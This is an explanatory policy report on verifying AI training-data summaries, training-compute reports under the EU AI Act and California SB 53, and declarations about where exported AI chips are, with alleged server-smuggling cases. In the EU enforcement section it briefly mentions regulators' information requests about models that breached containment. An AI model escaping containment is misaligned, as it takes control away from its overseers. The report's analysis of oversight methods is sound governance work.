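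The impact gap is the least persuasive of the three as an objection to summaries, because their readers need not be consumers. Shen and colleagues themselves recommend writing for journalists, researchers and other intermediaries. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports California in the case, gives a more specific reason for disclosure. It argues that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, and that without transparency the public cannot tell whether a developer has done so. But this safeguard depends on what is absent from the data, and summaries are worst at establishing that.

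### Why omissions are hard to find

Suppose a developer lists Wikipedia and a collection of court judgments as its only sources. An outsider can test whether the model is familiar with passages from the judgments. If it is, the developer probably used them. Showing that the list is complete is harder. The outsider could test for a few likely unlisted sources, such as well-known pirate libraries, but she would not think to test for a private archive she had never heard of.

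Shen and colleagues borrow two terms from statistics, *precision* for whether the developer really used what it disclosed and *recall* for whether it disclosed everything it used. Methods exist for testing both, but tests of recall generally need a candidate text to start from. Asking the model to recite a work does not reliably show whether the work was in its training data, because a model can retain a work without reproducing it on request, and models sometimes complete passages word for word that they were not trained on.

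### Membership inference

*Membership inference* is a statistical test of whether a given text or image was in a model's training data. In its simplest form, the tester gives the model a text and records the probability it assigns to each successive word. Models tend to assign slightly higher probabilities to text they were trained on. The tester then compares the probabilities with those for similar texts the model was not trained on, and flags the text if its probabilities are high enough.

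Membership inference tests, which try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, work poorly on large language models, which are trained on most documents only once or a few times among billions of others. Duan and colleagues tried several versions in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), using models whose training data is public. Most did barely better than guessing. Some earlier successes had come from comparing old training texts with newer unseen ones, so the test was partly detecting the date. Hayes and colleagues (2025) used a much stronger method, which trains many comparison models with and without the text. Given one training text and one unseen text, it still identified the training text less than 70% of the time under realistic conditions, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

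Testing a whole collection is more promising than testing a single article. If a test flags 5% of the articles a model trained on and wrongly flags 1% of those it did not, a flag on one article is only weak evidence that the model trained on it. But for a newspaper with 10,000 articles, the test would flag about 500 if the developer used them all and about 100 if it used none, and that difference is easy to detect.

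This conclusion depends on the false alarm rate really being 1%. If the newspaper's articles quote press releases that appear all over the web, the model may have been trained on those passages anyway, and the true rate could be 5%. The newspaper would then get its 500 flags even from a model that was never trained on the archive. To measure the rate properly, it needs articles that weren't in the training data but resemble the archive in every relevant way, and it may have none.

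A publisher can avoid this problem by planning ahead. It picks one of 1,000 meaningless strings at random, hides it in its pages, and later checks which of the 1,000 a model assigns the highest probability. A model that wasn't trained on the pages has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking the hidden string first. Shen and colleagues list such markers, known as *canaries*, among the directions for further research. Canaries don't help with books already in print, and a developer that filters out odd strings will remove them.

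Basic membership inference takes little computation because the tester runs the model only once on each text. The stronger version is impractical for an outsider testing a leading model because each comparison model would be expensive to train. Both usually need word probabilities, which providers of hosted models often withhold. The tester must also trust that the hosted model is the one the summary describes.

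### Confidential inspection

Letting someone read the data under conditions that keep it secret is a more direct way to check a summary. Courts already arrange this. In copyright litigation that authors brought against OpenAI, the two sides agreed in 2024 that the plaintiffs' representatives would examine training data on a secured computer without internet access. A regulator could do the same and publish only its findings.

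An inspector who has a list of works can search the training data for them, but a simple search for matching phrases misses paraphrases and translations. Shen and colleagues warn that models can learn to reproduce a text from altered fragments that share none of its longer phrases. So a developer could keep the substance of a work in the data and still pass the search.

Random sampling is better for finding sources that nobody thought to search for, but it can take far fewer samples if the inspector picks random words instead of random documents. Suppose a dataset contains ten billion web pages of 1,000 words each, plus the 196,640 pirated books of Books3 at 100,000 words each. An inspector who picks documents at random would need about 152,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding one of the books. If she picks random words and examines the document around each, about 1,500 are enough, because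 books make up a much larger share of the words than of the documents. Examining 1,500 documents at ten minutes each would take one person several weeks, and an AI model could do most of the reading.

Getting access is therefore a much bigger obstacle than the salaries. A developer that considers even a list of sources a trade secret will resist showing the contents, and the data may include private messages that the inspector should not read. Running an agreed search inside a trusted execution environment would let the inspector see only the results, but the developer could still remove the pirated books before the inspection.

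### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud addressed that problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). A *proof-of-training-data* is a procedure that lets a developer convince a checker which data produced a given model. Their version works roughly as follows:

1. The developer commits to the data by publishing a hash of it, along with the random numbers that fix the model's starting weights and the order of the data.
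2. During training it saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model.
3. Afterwards it gives the checker the data, the code and the checkpoints.
4. The checker picks some stretches between checkpoints, repeats the training on the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

If the developer secretly trained on other data during one of those stretches, the repeated run should end with different weights. The starting weights must also be fixed, because otherwise the developer could begin with a model already trained on the pirated books.

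The checker can also use the fact that models briefly remember recent training data especially well. A checkpoint should be unusually good at predicting the data declared for the period just before it. If it is not, the developer probably never used that data. This test takes far less computation than repeating the training, but it checks only whether the declared data was used. Finding undeclared data still depends mainly on the repeated runs.

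Those runs take a lot of computing power for large models. If training is divided into 1,000 equal stretches, repeating 59 of them takes about 6% of the original computing power. This gives about a 95% chance, by the sampling formula, of catching a developer that cheated in 5% of the stretches. A developer that put all its undeclared data into one stretch would have a 94% chance of avoiding detection. The checker can also miss small additions in a stretch it repeats. Two honest runs on AI chips rarely give exactly the same weights, so the checker has to allow for some difference.

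Researchers have since worked on zero-knowledge proofs of training, which would not require the developer to hand over its data and checkpoints and would cover every training step instead of a sample. Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented one in 2024 that took about 15 minutes to prove a single step for an image model with ten million parameters. Leading language models have many thousands of times more parameters and train for many steps, so the proofs would have to become vastly faster to generate before a regulator could demand them.

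Even a perfect proof would show only that the model was trained on the data behind a particular hash. The developer could have labelled a folder of pirated novels "licensed fiction" before computing the hash. Someone would still have to inspect the files, but the developer could no longer replace them beforehand without changing the hash.

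## Reports of the computing power used in training

A single number can describe the computing power, or *compute*, used to train a model, though not its training data. The European Union and California use that number to decide which developers have the strictest duties. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and training a large language model can take more than a million billion billion (10^24) of them.

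Compute appeals to lawmakers mainly because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. Developers also know roughly how much they will use before there is a model for regulators to test, because they have to reserve chips in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily.

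### The European and Californian thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, but the Commission follows them in enforcement. Under them, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training begins. The notice gives the number of operations to two significant digits and explains how the developer arrived at it. Developers can use any method they judge accurate to within 30%.

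The developer therefore calculates the figure itself, and the guidelines describe no step at which the Commission recalculates it. A developer whose own estimate is below the threshold sends no notice, so the Commission never receives the false figures that matter most. The Commission can still classify the model and fine the developer, but someone first has to suspect that the estimate was too low. The AI Office has few people to look for such cases. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about models that breached containment, not about compute.

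California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the bill's entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires developers to publish a report with each new model above that threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. The required contents do not include a compute figure, so outsiders may have no number to check.

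GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as trusting companies to choose and disclose their safety practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The law mostly lacks this verification for compute. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them to meet objections, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law does require the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition of a frontier model. When making its recommendation, the department must consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model meets the definition.

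### Estimating the total

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6*ND*

Training a model takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on, counting repeats. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameters. If the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, *N* is roughly the number in use.

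A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens takes

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

Suppose a developer trains a model using 6.3 × 10^24 operations. This is 63% of the European threshold of 10^25, so the developer need not notify anyone. The developer then uses another 4 × 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program grades the attempts, and further training makes successful behaviour more likely. If these extra operations count, the total is now 1.03 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

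Even when everyone agrees on what counts, the 30% margin means that if a developer honestly reports any figure above about 7.7 × 10^24, the true total could be more than 10^25.

### What the rules count

| Compute spent on | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The main training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, though not by name | Counts by name |
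| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate model to grade answers | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Does not count | Not mentioned |

The guidelines count any compute that contributes directly to updates of the model's parameters, though they don't mention reinforcement learning. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning is used to generate attempts, which closely resemble private synthetic data. The general rule is also to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. On the most natural reading, therefore, all 4 × 10^24 operations count and the developer must notify the Commission.

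If the developer instead uses the same amount of compute to generate synthetic data, that compute counts in full, but only if the data is private. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. Public synthetic data is exempt because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. The developer could therefore stay below the threshold by uploading its synthetic dataset to a public website, without changing the model.

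The European Commission treats all later work by the same developer as part of the model's lifecycle, so reinforcement learning a year after release can still take the model over the threshold. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, which here would be 2.1 × 10^24 operations.

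### Chip counts, power use and cloud bills

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides an inspector's work into confirming that AI chips were used as declared and showing that there were no undeclared uses. Its methods are meant for governments that distrust each other, so they have to withstand an opponent with the resources of a state. A regulator that checks a company may be able to use weaker methods.

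The easiest check is to estimate the total again from the hardware. The Commission's formula multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved, known as *utilisation*. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 50% utilisation, the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 3.5 million chip-hours for its main training run, or 37 days on 4,000 chips. The reinforcement learning would take another 23 days at the same utilisation.

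If the cloud company's invoices show that all 4,000 chips ran for 60 days, the declared run does not explain the last 23 days. The developer could reply that the main run took the full 60 days because inefficient software kept utilisation at 31%. The inspector would then need to know what utilisation to expect from that model on those chips, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

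One of the Commission's own examples shows how much the two methods' results can differ. In its guidelines, the Commission uses the 370,000 H100-hours on the model card of an unnamed one-billion-parameter language model to estimate its training compute at 6.5 × 10^23 operations, assuming 50% utilisation. For the formula 6*ND* to give the same result, the model would have had to train on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other language model in the guidelines' list. The assumed utilisation is probably much too high for this model, or the chip-hours include other work. An inspector who used the hardware estimate could accuse an honest developer of hiding most of its compute.

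Electricity meters offer another check on a developer's report. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 4,000 of them need up to 2.8 megawatts before cooling. A meter would show if the chips were busy during a month when the developer said they were idle. It is much less useful for finding out what the chips were doing, because answering customers' questions also takes power. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to tell training from other work by power use if a state is trying to disguise it. They think it could be feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code, because the inspectors could then record the power use of known workloads and compare it with the meter readings.

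These checks take almost no extra computing, and a regulator could ask for invoices and electricity records today. Analysing power use in detail would require purpose-built sensors and more research. The developer has to reveal how many chips it has and how long it used them, which competitors would like to know, but nobody needs to see the model or its data. The main weakness is that the records cover only the chips the inspector knows about. If the developer rented the chips for reinforcement learning from a second cloud company, the first company's invoices would be correct but would leave out that part of the training.

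### Re-running parts of the training

The checkpoint method for proving what data a model was trained on can also check how much compute the training used. If an inspector reruns a stretch of training and gets the same weights, they know what calculation took place and how many operations it needed. Adding up the operations in every stretch gives the total compute for the declared run.

Comparing the last declared checkpoint with the released model is a good way to find missing training stages. If the developer leaves out its reinforcement learning, the two will not match. The developer could try to hide the gap by declaring the whole reinforcement learning run as one of 1,000 ordinary stretches of training, which a random sample would probably miss. But an ordinary stretch takes 53 minutes in the example, and this one would take about 23 days. If the developer has to send the regulator a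 hash of each checkpoint as it saves it, the long delay between hashes will be obvious.

The method is much worse at finding the compute used to generate synthetic data. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a developer could use a 700-billion-parameter model to generate 2.9 trillion tokens for about 4 × 10^24 operations. If the developer kept the best tenth, an inspector would find 290 billion synthetic tokens in the training data. Even if she recognised all of them and knew which model wrote them, they would account for only a tenth of the compute, because the discarded text leaves no trace in the checkpoints.

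Dishonest developers may also overstate harmless work. Compute accounting requires an operator to explain how its chips were used. The operator could declare a deliberately wasteful job that uses up chip-hours only on paper, and train a forbidden model in the time saved. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop tests for code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

Repeating 59 of the 1,000 stretches in the example would take about 209,000 chip-hours, or 17 days on 500 chips. This would cost about $420,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The bigger obstacles are building a data centre that both sides trust and persuading the developer to send its weights, data and code there. A company might accept this from its own regulator, but a government is unlikely to accept it from a rival without very strong protection.

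### Certificates signed by the hardware

An inspector could use records that chips make during the work, instead of reconstructing it afterwards. A *workload certificate* is a form of attestation in which the hardware signs a record of what it computed. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could log traces of their activity for confidential analysis. They expect this approach to have the smallest margin of error of those they consider.

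Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a more elaborate version. It would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip, or a group of them, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor.
2. The second processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read all the data and instructions that pass between them.
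3. It signs statements about the work the chip has done.
4. The processors in many enclosures combine their statements into one, such as that a model's training took less than a given number of operations.

The regulator would see only the combined statement, not the exact total, the weights or the data. If someone tried to open an enclosure, it would erase the key that signs the statements. The owners could also configure the enclosure to destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

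Such certificates could cover everything done on the sealed chips. In principle, this includes generating synthetic data that the developer later discards, which re-running cannot detect. The certificates could also show that nobody had used a particular group of chips to train a model above the threshold. They would not cover chips outside the group, including the millions already sold without such enclosures.

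The technology was not ready in 2025. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version is feasible but expected early versions to compromise on security. The privacy features built into AI chips at the time did not support work spread over several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Scher and Thiergart were fairly optimistic about one design, which they thought engineers could develop and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips. Other designs would require owners to replace their chips. Baker and colleagues add that the parties would have to check that the manufactured chip matches its published design, because the chip maker might have built in a back door.

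Little secret information is exposed if the enclosures work, but a device that can verify how someone uses a chip can often also stop them using it. Petrie and colleagues describe a version that blocks the chip unless it receives an approved software update every few months. Whoever approved the updates would have great power over every developer that used the chips. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with such designs and suggest, for example, requiring several parties to agree before anyone can disable a chip.

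### Monitoring traffic between chips

Training a large model on thousands of chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, because each group of chips has to send the others its updates to the parameters. An inspector could install *network taps*, devices that copy this traffic, and compare the copies with the traffic that the declared training run should produce. A tap would detect a developer that reported using its chips only to answer customers' questions during a month when they were exchanging parameter updates.

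Baker and colleagues think network taps could work with existing AI chips, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. Researchers would also have to find a way to show from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work. The traffic can reveal the model itself, so both sides would have to vet the taps and analyse the recordings inside a secure facility.

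Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler method that limits the traffic instead of reading it. Inspectors divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. Text is small enough to pass through a slow connection, so models running on the chips can still answer users' questions. But one full set of updates for a 70-billion-parameter model is about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending it at one megabyte a second takes 39 hours, and training requires many thousands of such updates. A single group of 128 H100s working alone at 50% utilisation would take five years to reach the European threshold.

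Limiting communication between groups of chips requires only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the developer's code, though inspectors need physical access to the data centre to ensure that nobody adds a cable. The limit helps prevent large training runs in data centres meant for other work, but a developer that is openly training a model can't accept it. It also doesn't stop developers from generating synthetic data, since each group can produce text by itself. Developers could get around the limit if they found ways to train with far less communication, and Scher and Thiergart count such progress among the main difficulties for any verification scheme.

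### Chips that nobody declared

None of these methods detects work on chips that the inspector doesn't know about. The thresholds are too low for inspectors to concentrate on very large data centres, which are harder to hide. At 50% utilisation, 5,000 H100s would pass the European threshold in 47 days. Several smaller sites could also train a model together, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. Tracking the chips themselves is another way to find undeclared ones, but it also has problems with false declarations.

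People are the other main source of evidence. Hiding a second cluster means paying for it, running it and moving the model between sites, and some employees will know. Baker and colleagues' six ways to verify compliance include protected whistleblowing, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. These three need no new technology, so they are available now, whereas Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the hardware methods until much more research is done. Nobody knows how well the human methods would work, since that depends on how many people know about the cluster and how loyal they are. SB 53 already protects employees who report certain risks or breaches of the law, so California may be more likely to learn of a hidden training run from an employee than from checking a published document.

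### Whether compute measures danger

Critics object that even an accurate compute figure may be a poor measure of risk. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Under its guidelines, a model that can only play chess is not a general-purpose model, even if its training took ten times the compute that normally indicates a general-purpose model.

The more worrying errors are the capable models that a threshold misses. Better training methods allow developers to reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models. A developer can also use *distillation*, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, about 7% of the European threshold. If the model learned from one that took 10^26 operations, it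 may have picked up some of the larger model's most dangerous abilities. Under the guidelines, developers don't count the compute used to train the large model, although they do count any used to generate private text for the small one. Neither threshold covers the compute that a model uses to work through each answer after release, which can also make it more capable.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even if inspectors could prove that a model was trained with fewer than a given number of operations, someone would still have to show that this limit addresses the danger.

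The objection is strong against treating a low compute figure as evidence that a model is safe. It is weaker against using compute to decide which models need closer testing, because a filter can be useful even if it makes mistakes. Tests of a model's abilities are more relevant to danger, but they are expensive and can begin only once there is a model to test. Regulators can reasonably use compute to choose which models to test first, provided they can also examine models the filter misses.

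In the EU, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach. California's law has no such exceptions. Legislators narrowed the bill to exclude models below its compute threshold, so it does not cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however dangerous. The Department of Technology can recommend a different definition, but the legislature would have to change the law.

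## Declarations of where AI chips are and who uses them

Inspectors can account for a chip's working hours only if they know that the chip exists and where it is. The US government also wants to know where advanced AI chips are because it restricts their export to China on national security grounds. Anyone sending these chips, or servers containing them, to mainland China or Hong Kong needs a licence from the Department of Commerce. Officials rarely see a server again after it leaves the United States, so they mostly rely on what the seller and the buyer wrote about it.

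### Licence applications, end-user statements and shipping records

In a licence application, the exporter describes the goods, their recipient and their intended use. In an end-user statement, the buyer declares that it will use the goods itself and typically promises not to pass them on without permission. The shipping record names the recipient and the destination country. Officials can compare these papers with one another and check the names against lists of banned buyers. That catches careless smugglers, but a company that isn't on those lists and has consistent papers will pass. After delivery, the buyer can also ship the servers elsewhere, and the papers will still show the original recipient and destination.

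Until recently, exports to some destinations needed no licence, so officials had no application to check. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles case in which the shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. Exports to those countries did not require a licence at the time, and the paperwork looked valid when the goods left the United States. On 16 November 2026 the Department of Commerce announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Officials will now see more applications, but these also rely on what applicants declare.

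### The dummy servers

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the allegations. The servers allegedly travelled as follows:

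1. A company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, ordered servers from the manufacturer as if for its own use.
2. The manufacturer assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1.
3. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes.
4. The boxes went to China.

The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly produced false records naming Company-1 as the end user so that the manufacturer's staff would approve the sales. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

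The manufacturer and the government both sent people to check the servers. In August 2025 the manufacturer's compliance team counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas standing in for servers already in China. Before a Department of Commerce inspection that December, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto replicas and their boxes. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors also allege that Sun posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered questions during the inspection.

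Counting boxes with the right stickers is a label check, even when done in person, because a sticker that identifies a server can be attached to something else. The August auditors would have learned more by trying to switch on just one of the dummies than they did by counting all 2,107.

Sun pleaded guilty to four conspiracy counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Much of this account remains unproven in court because Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia, which designed the chips.

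Other prosecutors describe similar methods. Three defendants allegedly named Thai companies as the buyers of servers bound for China, according to the US Department of Justice. Workers at a Houston warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings on goods with labels for an invented brand, SANDKYAN. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) describes another alleged scheme that relied on false paperwork and shipments through third countries.

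These cases include only discovered schemes, so they can't be used to estimate how often export papers are false. But Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules.

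### Measuring distance by reply time

A chip with its own secret key can provide better evidence than a sticker. Petrie and colleagues suggest checking how close a chip is to trusted landmarks, which can be servers at known locations. A test of this kind works as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into the chip and records the matching public key.
2. A landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
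3. The chip signs the number and sends back the signature.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key.
5. The landmark converts the reply time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The signature shows which chip answered. The number has to be random because otherwise someone could collect the chip's signatures in advance and replay them from a machine near the landmark.

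Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 1 millisecond, the two messages together travelled at most 200 km, so the chip is within 100 km. In general, for a reply time *t* and a signal speed *v*, the greatest possible distance is

*d* = *vt*/2.

Delay can make a chip look farther away, but it cannot make it look closer. Cables take detours, busy network equipment holds messages up, and the chip needs time to compute the signature. All of this lengthens the reply time and therefore raises the estimated distance. A dishonest owner can add more delay but cannot make the signal travel faster. The one complication is that radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through fibre, so a cautious checker would use the speed of light in a vacuum:

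| Reply time | Greatest distance at fibre speed | Greatest distance at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 3 milliseconds | 300 km | 450 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 40 milliseconds | 4,000 km | 6,000 km |

Suppose a company buys servers for a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, and a landmark in Singapore gets replies from them in 3 milliseconds. The servers must then be within 450 km of Singapore, so they cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 km away, or on the mainland, which is farther. The test is rough but precise enough here. It would be harder to use in Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from the Chinese border. Replies would have to reach a landmark there in about a millisecond or less, leaving little time to compute a signature.

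A slow reply is weak evidence of where a chip is. A 40-millisecond reply could come from almost anywhere in China, or from Johor over a bad connection. A missing reply is just as ambiguous. A smuggler would probably stop the chip from replying to the landmarks, but an honest owner might have it switched off in a box, and Company-1 was supposedly keeping its servers in storage. A location rule therefore needs a deadline for replies and someone to investigate the chips that miss it.

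The checker also has to trust the landmarks and the manufacturer's record of keys. Physical tampering can defeat hardware keys, so even a fast reply with a valid signature is not conclusive.

### Who is using the chip

A location test does not show who is using a chip or for what. A Chinese developer can rent servers in Malaysia over the internet, and those servers will pass the test because they are in Malaysia. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

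The Department of Commerce now also has rules on remote access. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia plans to apply them to servers with its chips worldwide. But a cloud company knows its customers largely from what they declare when they open an account. A customer who gives the name of a Singaporean firm has made another end-user statement, this time without any goods that could be tracked. To find out what the customer is doing, someone would have to check what the chips compute, using the same methods and facing the same difficulties as in checking reports of training compute.

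### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026. Under the version that a House committee approved in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Department of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips within a year of enactment. The mechanism would allow reliable checks on whether someone had illegally diverted the chips. The duty would apply only "to the maximum extent practicable".

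The department would choose the mechanism. It could require location tests based on reply time, but periodic on-site audits would also satisfy the bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists a third option, company attestations, which are statements by a company rather than attestations signed by hardware. If the department chose this option, the law would require another declaration, even though Congress wrote it because export declarations were unreliable.

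The bill is one of three on chip security that senators may add to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 3 December Scott backed a set of chip bills that members of his committee want in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico.

Nvidia is introducing location checks without a law that requires them. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would expand its export compliance programmes and require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software uses technical readings from servers and communication delays to assess whether chips are at their authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It already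 covers more than 100,000 chips. Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026) reports that Nvidia will also send inspectors to sites.

The requirement will miss buyers that are not cloud companies. In a Tampa case, the alleged buyer of chips bound for China was a firm called Janford Realtor, which had never completed a property deal.

Nvidia charges nothing for the software, so a cloud company's direct cost is installing and running it. A whole system of location checks costs more, because someone also has to pay for maintaining the landmarks and visiting the sites whose chips stop responding.

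### The dispute over tracking

Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, both want stricter enforcement. Warren said she had not met any American who would let the Chinese military use American AI technology against the United States. Three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, support the bill for commercial reasons and acknowledged that they would profit. They told congressional leaders that better verification would speed up export approvals and lead to larger contracts, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report.

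Baker and colleagues argue that restrictions on whole countries also block harmless uses of chips, and that if officials could verify how buyers used the chips, American companies might be able to sell more without weakening national security. Verifying use would take much more than a location test, however.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip makers including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Its members also fear losing exports. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives were more positive in private, and recalls their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Less than three weeks after Foster spoke, Nvidia told its foreign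 cloud customers to install software that estimates the location of their chips. Rough location checks therefore seem feasible, though nobody has yet shown that they work against determined smugglers.

Chip makers' security concerns are more persuasive. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly against building backdoors or remote "kill switches" into chips, because hackers could use them too. A chip can sign a random number without having a backdoor or a kill switch. But Petrie and colleagues point out that similar hardware could stop a chip from working unless it proved that it was near a landmark. A bank in Jakarta cannot easily tell whether a chip that reports its location could also be shut down remotely, so it may prefer a supplier from another country.

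Chinese officials have raised the same fear. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip it had designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of one. China has an obvious interest in opposing a measure meant to keep chips away from it, but any country that depends on foreign chips could reasonably ask who else can control them. Petrie and colleagues would publish the complete design of their security hardware so that every side could examine it. This would answer part of the objection if buyers could also confirm that their chips matched the design.

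### Inspecting a sample of servers

Physical inspectors can check that a server is real and look for signs of tampering, which can't be done from a distant landmark. The dummy servers at the August 2025 inspection show why inspectors should choose servers at random from the manufacturer's sales records, switch them on and have the chips sign a random number. Inspectors should also arrive with little or no warning. Rehman, who has no legal training, criticises the Chip Security Act for requiring only "periodic" audits, since owners who know the date can prepare for it. Sun allegedly swapped the stickers on the eve of the government's inspection.

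Large-scale smuggling is easy to detect this way. If a quarter of a buyer's servers were dummies, 11 random inspections would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. Even if only 5% were dummies, 59 inspections would very probably find one, as in the earlier sampling example. If two inspectors at $200 an hour each spent half an hour together on each server, checking 59 servers would take about four working days and cost about $12,000 plus travel, compared with the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly reached China in a few weeks.

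Permission to inspect is harder to get, because American inspectors need the cooperation of the owner and usually of the host government. A cloud company will not want strangers handling machines that hold its customers' data. Inspectors may also have a conflict of interest. The auditors who counted the dummy servers worked for the company that had sold the servers, and Nvidia's inspectors will also be checking their employer's customers.

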